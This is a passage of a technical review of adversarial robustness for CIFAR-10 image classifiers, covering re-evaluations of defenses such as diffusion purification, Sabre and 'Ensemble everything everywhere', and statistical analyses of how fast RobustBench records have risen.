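| Lee and Kim, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | one | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | one | 46.88% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | one | 45.31% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | WRN-70-16 | one | 45.83% |
| *Towards Understanding*, 2024 | WRN-28-10 | one | 62.11% |
| *Towards Understanding*, 2024 | WRN-28-10 | any of 20, after the attack | 56.25% |
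| *DiffHammer*, 2024 | WRN-70-16 | any of 10, at every step | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WRN-28-10 | one | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WRN-28-10 | any of 20, after the attack | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WRN-70-16 | any of 10, at every step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WRN-70-16 | majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WRN-70-16 | majority of 128 | 47.72% |

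With one purification per image, most of the re-evaluations agree on 45% to 51%. The exception is 62.11%, which Kassis and colleagues attribute to faulty gradients. The much lower figures since 2024 come largely from giving the attacker more chances. If a model mislabels an attacked image with probability $p$ on each run, the image survives $N$ runs with probability

$$(1-p)^N.$$

A randomized network that gets an image right nine times out of ten will get it right in all ten runs only 35% of the time. A deterministic network gives the same answer every time, so repeated runs cannot lower its score.

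Whether retries should count depends on the application. A spammer can resubmit a message endlessly, while a login system may block a user after ten failures. Comparing 17.19% with the leaderboard figures is still harsh, because the attack ran for up to 100 steps with ten purifications at each, while the 89.06% clean accuracy listed next to it comes from a single purification. Some unmodified images might also be misclassified at least once if they were purified as many times.

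A majority vote makes for a fairer comparison, because it gives the model one fairly stable answer per image. Kassis and colleagues recommend it for anyone who uses purification. The vote left 39.45% with ten purifications and 47.72% with 128, at clean accuracies of about 91% and 92%. On 256 test images the margin of error is about six points, so neither result is clearly different from the 2017 network's 44.04%. (Kassis and colleagues also cut accuracy to almost zero with smooth changes to the image, but they limited those changes by visible similarity and not by the 8/255 budget.)

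Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker with accurate gradients can steer the diffusion model used for purification, because it is itself a neural network. That model was meant to pull any input back towards natural images. Results for GDMP, a related defense that guides purification to keep the output close to the input, fit this argument. Its robust accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA, but Lee and Kim reduced it to 24.06% with better gradients. Without the guidance, robust accuracy was 38.44%, so a feature meant to improve the defense gave attackers another way to defeat it.

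MimicDiffusion builds the cleaned image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67% with a WRN-28-10. Standard software does not compute gradients through that guidance by default, so the original evaluation had no meaningful gradient. Kassis and colleagues corrected this and measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications, or 2.73% when a single misclassified purification counted as a failure.

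Purification does not seem to help a robust classifier either. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network. But when Lee and Kim tried this with Gowal and colleagues' 2021 network, its accuracy under PGD fell from 69.03% to 58.24% with a moderate amount of noise and to 52.97% with more.

Researchers still propose new versions of diffusion-based purification and test them with AutoAttack. In one comparison, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports gains of 0.27 points under AutoAttack and 2.55 under PGD. Since AutoAttack overstated DiffPure's accuracy by almost 17 points, the 0.27-point gain is very weak evidence of better robustness.

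### Sabre and its two repairs

Sabre, which appeared at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading computer security conference, filters an image and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. Its developers claimed it was three times as robust as the best earlier work, because the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 11% of images instead of 29%.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found signs of a flawed evaluation in Sabre's published results alone. Sabre kept about 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. On a set of speech recordings, it scored 83.57% with no attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. These signs were so familiar that Carlini had GPT-4 identify them from a published checklist, then confirmed its answers. Sabre's developers replied that its filter removes more from noisier inputs, and that language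 models should not judge research.

The developers had also described Sabre as almost equally robust to weak and adaptive attacks. They told Carlini they meant that AutoAttack did no better than PGD, but AutoAttack is a fixed attack, not an adaptive one. They thought that designing an attack for Sabre itself was outside the scope of the paper.

The immediate cause of Sabre's high score was one line of evaluation code that replaced a filter's usable gradient with BPDA's poor approximation. When Carlini removed the line, Sabre's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

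The developers accepted the result and added a step that the paper had not mentioned, which rounds each colour value to one decimal place. They wanted the rounding to have a usable gradient, but made an error. For a colour value multiplied by ten, $u$, their code computes

$$r(u) = \lfloor u \rfloor - c\,u + (0 \text{ or } 1),$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant. Between jumps the slope is $-c$, so the gradient has the wrong sign and sends an attack away from adversarial examples. Carlini called it the most extreme gradient masking he had ever seen. With a sensible gradient for the rounding step, attacks succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. He had trained that model himself from the developers' code, because they had not supplied one, and they objected that the CIFAR-10 version needed a different adjustment.

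In late May 2024 the developers released a second repair, about 300 lines of changes, together with a trained CIFAR-10 model. The new code rounded values to eight levels without smoothing the steps between them. This made the gradient zero everywhere, so PGD could not make progress and the model appeared to keep 90% accuracy. Carlini broke it the same day. He removed the rounding while searching for adversarial examples and restored it for the final test, in which the developers' model scored 0%.

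### Ensemble everything everywhere

The 72% claim for "Ensemble everything everywhere" looked more credible, partly because it was not much higher than genuine results. The defense, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, needs no adversarial training. It gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and takes separate predictions from several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by scaling down layers and classes with unusually high scores, then taking the third-highest score for each class, so one fooled layer cannot determine the answer.

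The model's developers offered visual evidence as well as the AutoAttack result. When they altered a blank image until the model classified it as a cat, cat-like shapes appeared. Adversarially trained networks also produce such shapes, whereas a model with useless gradients would be expected to produce meaningless noise.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained a model with the public code and attacked 100 test images:

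| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a version with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the model's randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |
| Best of this and another adaptive attack | 10.9% |

The original evaluation missed two sources of gradient masking. Random noise made the loss so jagged that ordinary attacks got stuck, and CrossMax masked much of the remaining gradient signal. A simple check would have raised doubts earlier. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, the original attack found it only 60% of the time.

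The 72% and 11% figures come from different models. The 72% model was larger, trained for longer and never released, so the direct comparison is between 61.8% and 10.9%. The larger model probably has the same weaknesses, since they come from the defense's design rather than the model's size.

An early version of the attackers' report overstated how far robust accuracy fell. Their code ran several attacks in a row and restarted the budget for each one, so the final changes could be up to ten times too large. After Fort found the bug, the group saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

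### Why adversarially trained networks barely move

RobustBench lists eleven adversarially trained networks from 2020 and 2021 that DeepMind researchers tested with MultiTargeted as well as AutoAttack. The additional attack lowered their scores by between 0.01 and 0.13 points, with a median of 0.04, or four test images. The table compares some of them with models that add something to a trained network:

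| Model | AutoAttack | Lowest known result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 66.58% | 66.56% | 0.02 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021), WRN-70-16 | 66.11% | 66.10% | 0.01 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021), 18-layer network | 58.63% | 58.50% | 0.13 |
| MixedNUTS, an ensemble | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 |
| MeanSparse on the WRN-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |

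Adversarial training changes only how a model is trained, so the finished model is an ordinary deterministic network. Standard software computes its gradients exactly, so AutoAttack can rely on them. The four defenses that fell added a solver, random noise, rounding or an unusual voting rule at test time, which gave the attack's search bad information.

The 2017 network was the target of a public challenge and years of attacks, yet no result in its record is more than 0.05 points below AutoAttack's. This is evidence against the idea that adversarially trained networks look stable because they offer attackers nothing unusual to exploit and so attract less effort.

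Zhang and colleagues claim that every empirical defense not based on adversarial training has eventually been broken, excluding methods that come with a guarantee, such as certification. They also note that breaking a defense no longer takes new ideas, only careful use of old ones, so they want developers to try every known attack before making any claims.

### Attacks stronger than AutoAttack

Small drops under MultiTargeted are reassuring, but the test is not very independent of AutoAttack, because APGD-T, the strongest part of AutoAttack on most of these networks, also targets each wrong class in turn. A general attack that searched differently might find more adversarial examples.

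Six of the leaderboard's top ten entries are ordinary adversarially trained networks from 2023 and 2024, including the leader at 73.71%, and none of the six has a known result below its AutoAttack score. This may reflect a lack of attempts, because the leaderboard lists a lower result only when somebody runs a stronger attack and reports it. All the measured drops are in older networks with scores below 67%, and how far a better general attack would lower the 73.71% is unknown.

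Only a fairly large drop would change the ranking. The closest two of the six networks are Peng and colleagues', at 71.07%, and the one it overtook, at 70.69%. To reverse their order, an attack would have to lower the first network's accuracy by over 0.38 points more than the second's, almost three times the largest drop that MultiTargeted has produced.

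## How many points a year has real progress been?

The best score that has held up rose from 44.04% in June 2017 to 73.71% in April 2024, a gain of 29.67 points in 6.8 years, or 4.3 points a year. No higher score has held up on the leaderboard since, so the average through the end of 2025 is 3.5 points a year. Progress slowed over the period, from about 8 points a year before May 2019 to about 2 a year after October 2020.

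### The record, step by step

The table dates each record to the month its paper first appeared and uses the AutoAttack scores on RobustBench. The last column gives the share of the previous record holder's errors that the new record holder removed.

| Date | Record holder | Robust accuracy | Points gained | Months since last record | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | – | – | – |
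| January 2019 | TRADES | 53.08% | 9.04 | 19 | 16.2% |
| January 2019 | ImageNet pre-training | 54.92% | 1.84 | 0 | 3.9% |
| May 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 4.61 | 4 | 10.2% |
| April 2020 | Weight perturbation | 60.04% | 0.51 | 11 | 1.3% |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.88% | 5.84 | 6 | 14.6% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.58% | 0.70 | 5 | 2.1% |
| February 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | 4.11 | 23 | 12.3% |
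| August 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 0.38 | 6 | 1.3% |
| April 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 2.64 | 8 | 9.1% |

The table leaves out an October 2020 network with 60.65% robust accuracy because the 65.88% network appeared in the same month. It also leaves out MeanSparse, whose robust accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an adaptive attack.

The record rose by a mean of 3.7 points a year from 2018 to 2025, but the median annual gain was only 1.7 points, and more than half of the total gain came in 2019. The record rose by 15.49 points in 2019, 6.35 in 2020, 0.70 in 2021, 4.49 in 2023 and 2.64 in 2024. It did not change in 2018, 2022 or 2025.

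The long-run average is a poor guide to any single year. In a 2021 forecasting competition, forecasters expected 70.4% by mid-2022, almost four points above the record at the time and a normal year's gain by that average. The record didn't move in that period, and it passed 70.4% only in February 2023.

### How the choice of dates changes the rate

| Start | End | Points gained | Years | Points a year |
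|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017, 44.04% | April 2024, 73.71% | 29.67 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| June 2017, 44.04% | End of 2025, 73.71% | 29.67 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| June 2017, 44.04% | July 2026, 73.71% | 29.67 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| June 2017, 44.04% | October 2024, 75.28% (MeanSparse, since lowered) | 31.24 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| June 2017, 44.04% | End of 2025, 75.28% (the same) | 31.24 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| June 2017, 44.04% | End of 2025, 74.97% (the transformer, unconfirmed) | 30.93 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
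| June 2017, 52.19% (the 2017 method with later settings) | April 2024, 73.71% | 21.52 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| December 2013, 0% (no defense) | April 2024, 73.71% | 73.71 | 10.3 | 7.1 |

The disputed scores at the top of the leaderboard hardly affect the rate of progress, which is between 3.5 and 3.7 points a year to the end of 2025 whichever of the three models ends the series. The end date matters more, because stopping at the last record leaves out the flat period that followed and raises the rate by almost a point.

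The right end date depends on whether accuracy really stopped rising. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard dated later than 2024, but the leaderboard had also become less active. At the end of August 2025, RobustBench's public code had not changed for five months. The rate of 3.3 points a year to July 2026 may therefore partly reflect how often people submit models.

The rate over a shorter period depends more on the choice of start and end dates. From October 2020 to April 2024 the record rose by 7.83 points, or 2.2 points a year. If the period starts one month earlier, when the record was still 60.04%, the rate is 3.8 points a year, because the period then includes the 5.84-point jump of October 2020.

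The last two rows of the table change the starting score. Starting from the 52.19% that Pang and colleagues later reached with better settings for the 2017 network lowers the rate up to May 2019 from 8.1 points a year to 3.8, and removes most of the apparent slowdown between 2019 and 2020. But nobody had those settings in 2017, and finding them was progress too. The row that starts in 2013, when researchers first described adversarial examples, includes the largest gain, from 0% to 44.04%, which the usual starting point leaves out.

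The yearly rate also depends on how models are dated. RobustBench lists a conference and year for most papers, and a month for those that have appeared only as preprints. By those labels, the 44.04% network dates from 2018 and Carmon and colleagues' network from 2019, a gain of 15.5 points in one year. If the networks are dated by first appearance, the same gain took 23 months. The whole record spans six years by the labels, an average gain of 4.9 points a year.

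The labels also change. In a copy of the leaderboard that Carlini gave to language models as a test question, Cui and colleagues' 67.73% network has the date May 2023. RobustBench now lists it under NeurIPS 2024. Carlini's question asked for the best defense of each year, and the leaderboard's labels give this series:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
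| Best new defense | 44.04% | 59.53% | 65.87% | 66.56% | 65.79% | 71.07% | 69.71% |

The series falls in 2022 and 2024 because it shows each year's best new entry, not the best result so far. It omits the 73.71% network, which appeared after this copy of the data was made.

### The rate with the ingredients held fixed

Record holders used larger networks and more images over time, so the overall rate mixes better methods with bigger budgets. Comparing like with like gives lower rates in most cases:

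| Held fixed | First score | Last improvement | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, no added images | 44.04%, June 2017 | 58.04%, June 2021 | 14.00 | 3.5 |
| No added images, any network | 57.20%, October 2020 | 58.09%, 2024 | 0.89 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| WRN-28-10, any added images | 59.53%, May 2019 | 67.73%, May 2023 | 8.20 | 2.1 |
| WRN-28-10, extra real images | 59.53%, May 2019 | 62.80%, October 2020 | 3.27 | 2.3 |
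| WRN-28-10, generated images | 60.75%, March 2021 | 67.73%, May 2023 | 6.98 | 3.2 |
| WRN-70-16, generated images | 64.25%, March 2021 | 70.69%, February 2023 | 6.44 | 3.4 |

The rate in the first row depends heavily on the date of the 58.04% network. RobustBench lists it under a 2022 conference, which would make the rate 2.8 points a year. An older version of the software guide by Croce and colleagues lists a network with the same architecture and identical scores under another title, dated June 2021. With the earlier date, networks trained without added images gained 0.84 points in the eight months after October 2020 and then 0.05 points in about three years.

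Better settings for the original method account for 8.15 of the 14 points in the first row. The other 5.85 points, spread over four years, come to about 1.5 a year.

The gain in the second row would be 2.87 points in five months if it included Rebuffi and colleagues' unlisted network from March 2021, which reached 60.07%. No listed network has scored higher since.

Holding the architecture constant removes less of the progress than excluding added images. Between May 2019 and May 2023, the overall record rose by 11.16 points, while the best WRN-28-10 with added images rose by 8.20 points, from 59.53% to 67.73%, almost three quarters as much. Between October 2020 and April 2024, the overall record rose by 7.83 points, but the best listed result without added images rose by only 0.89. Most of the recent progress therefore depends on added images. The WRN-28-10 comparison does not hold training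 resources constant, since the 67.73% network had 40 times as many added images available as the 59.53% network.

### Points or errors?

Robust error, the share of test images on which the attacker succeeds or the model is wrong anyway, fell from 55.96% to 26.29%. (With MeanSparse's original score it would be 24.72%.) If errors shrink by the same fraction $r$ each year, then

$$26.29 = 55.96\,(1-r)^{6.83}, \qquad r \approx 10.5\%.$$

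At that pace, errors halve about every 6.3 years. The slowdown looks milder on this scale:

| Period | Points gained | Points a year | Errors removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to May 2019 | 15.49 | 8.1 | 15.6% |
| May 2019 to October 2020 | 6.35 | 4.5 | 11.4% |
| October 2020 to April 2024 | 7.83 | 2.2 | 7.2% |

The rate in points per year fell by a factor of 3.6 between the first period and the last, but the rate of error reduction fell by a factor of only 2.2, because each point is a larger share of the errors when fewer remain. One more point removes 1.8% of the errors at 44.04% accuracy and 3.8% at 73.71%. The generated images of February 2023 added less than half as many points as TRADES had, yet they removed 12.3% of the remaining errors, compared with 16.2% for TRADES.

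For someone relying on a classifier, the error is usually the more useful figure, since halving it halves the number of images the classifier gets wrong under attack. But using error ratios to measure progress treats zero error as achievable. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that humans reach roughly 90%, and the gap to that level fell from 45.96 to 16.29 points, or about 14% a year. Using a lower ceiling makes past progress look faster and leaves less room for further improvement.

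The errors can also be split into clean error and boundary error, as in the TRADES paper:

| | 2017 network | 2024 network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 12.86% | 6.32% |
| Wrong only under attack | 43.10% | 19.97% |
| Total robust error | 55.96% | 26.29% |

Errors on ordinary images and the additional errors caused by attacks both fell by slightly more than half. About 6.5 points of the 29.67-point gain in robust accuracy came from better classification of ordinary images, and the other 23.1 came from greater resistance to attack.

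### Which steps are too small to rank?

The 10,000 test images are a sample of all the similar pictures that somebody could have collected, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. If a network withstands attack on a share $p$ of all such pictures, the standard error of its score on $n$ of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0046,$$

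or 0.46 points at an accuracy of 70%. About 95% of samples would give a score within 0.9 points of the true value. If two networks each had their own 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.65 points, and chance could easily explain a gap of up to 1.3.

RobustBench tests every network on the same images, which makes comparisons much more precise. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and images on which both networks succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first network gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and if the networks are equally robust its standard error is about

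$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

McNemar's test uses the same idea. If two networks are equally robust, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, so the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses the exact version of this test to compare attacks that change only a few pixels. For each network, it reports how many images only one of the two attacks broke. The new attack was significantly stronger than an established combination of attacks in eight of 18 main settings and level with it in nine.

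The closest step in the record is the one from 70.69% to 71.07%, a gap of 38 images. Suppose the two networks disagree on 300 images, splitting them 169 to 131. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If they disagree on 800, splitting them 419 to 381, the figure is about 19%, and the order of the two networks is uncertain. In general, a gap of $g$ images passes the usual 5% threshold if

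$$b + c < \left(\frac{g}{1.96}\right)^2.$$

| Step | Gap in images | Significant if the networks disagree on fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 70.69% to 71.07%, August 2023 | 38 | 376 images |
| 67.31% to 67.73%, WRN-28-10, 2023 | 42 | 459 images |
| 59.53% to 60.04%, April 2020 | 51 | 677 images |
| 65.88% to 66.58%, March 2021 | 70 | 1,276 images |
| 53.08% to 54.92%, January 2019 | 184 | 8,813 images |

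The leaderboard gives only totals, so we don't know how many images each pair of networks disagrees on. Two networks at about 71% with unrelated errors would disagree on roughly 4,100 images. Real networks share many of their errors, but probably not enough to bring the disagreements for the first three gaps safely below their limits. The March 2021 step may or may not be significant. The January 2019 step would be significant even with unrelated errors, and any gap above 196 images is significant however much the networks disagree. The networks behind these steps are public, so anyone with enough computing time could attack both networks in a pair and count the disagreements.

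Among networks trained without added images, the improvement from 58.04% to 58.09% is not statistically significant at the 5% level, however many images the two networks disagree on. The gap is five images. Even if two equally accurate networks disagreed on only five images, all five would favor the same network about 6% of the time.

Pairing also helps with smaller samples. Kai Wang measured a gain of 2.3 points for the distance-based classifier on 2,500 images. With separate samples of that size, the gain would just miss significance. On the same images, it is significant unless the two classifiers disagree on more than a third of them. A larger sample would not resolve the other doubts about that result.

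Over the full period, sampling error is small relative to the gain. Even without pairing, the 29.67-point gain has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, or 0.2 points a year.

These comparisons are between particular trained networks, and a method's results vary slightly between training runs. Repeated runs by Gowal and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues varied by one or two tenths of a point. A statistically significant gap of 0.4 points between two networks would still be weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

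### One test set, used for years

The formulas above assume that researchers chose their networks without using the test images. But researchers have tested at least 98 published models, and many more unpublished ones, on the same 10,000 test images. Picking the highest score favours models that happened to suit those images.

Picking the highest score among many networks overstates the winner's true robust accuracy, by roughly 1.2 points at most. That limit assumes 98 equally robust networks with independent sampling errors of 0.46 points, in which case the best score would be about 2.5 standard errors too high. The real bias is smaller because the networks share one test set, which makes their errors far from independent, and because they are not equally robust.

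Tuning on the test set adds to the problem, because each round of feedback lets a researcher adjust the next network to the same images. This happens even in careful work. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) chose when to stop training by attacking a subset of the test images. They used PGD to avoid fitting their choices to AutoAttack, but they could still fit them to the test images. A single choice of this kind seems to raise measured accuracy only slightly, since Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points when they used held-out training images instead.

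A bias that inflates every score equally would leave the yearly rate unchanged. For the real rate to be half a point a year lower than the measured rate, the inflation would have to have grown by 3.4 points between 2017 and 2024. Nothing in the record suggests an effect that large, but attacking the same networks on newly collected images would test for it directly.

### What more computation buys

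Debenedetti and colleagues summarized the record as a rise from 44% to 71% in six years. That is 4.5 points a year, close to the 4.4 calculated from exact dates for the same two networks. They were more interested in how much computing power the gains required, and in how much longer adding more could keep raising the score.

They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand hours of graphics-processor time. The networks ranged from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16. The researchers varied the loss, the activation function and the number of attack steps in training, and trained with and without a million generated images. They then divided the range of computation into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted the curve

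$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{operations})^{0.01}.$$

With an exponent of 0.01, doubling the computation multiplies accuracy by $2^{0.01} \approx 1.007$, which turns 60% into 60.4%. Ten times the computation gives 61.4%. Electricity use grows almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95, so that 1.4-point gain takes about nine times as much electricity.

The curve can't reliably predict how much more computation it would take to go from 60% to 70%. The published exponent, 0.01, implies about five million times as much, but it is given to only two decimal places. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which gives a range from more than 20 trillion times down to about 30,000. The curve also summarizes only one set of training methods with at most a million generated images, and the best network in the study reached only 60.14%.

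Later work did better by changing more than the amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used about 6.7 times as much computation to gain the last 2.1 points of their record, while an exponent of 0.01 would give only 1.4 points for that increase. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that extra computation helped more with generated images, and recommended research on producing and using such data.

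Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 63.58% that Gowal and colleagues had reported for a WRN-70-16 trained with a million generated images. They rebuilt the recipe from the papers and the released code but got 59.92%. The 3.66-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the pace since October 2020. They suspected that the method is sensitive to small details of training, but accepted that an exact reproduction might still be possible. They did not repeat their runs to get confidence intervals, because training one network of this size took more than 16 days on four processors. The gap does not affect the leaderboard scores, because RobustBench attacks the developers' own trained networks, but another team that follows the same recipe may not get the same score.
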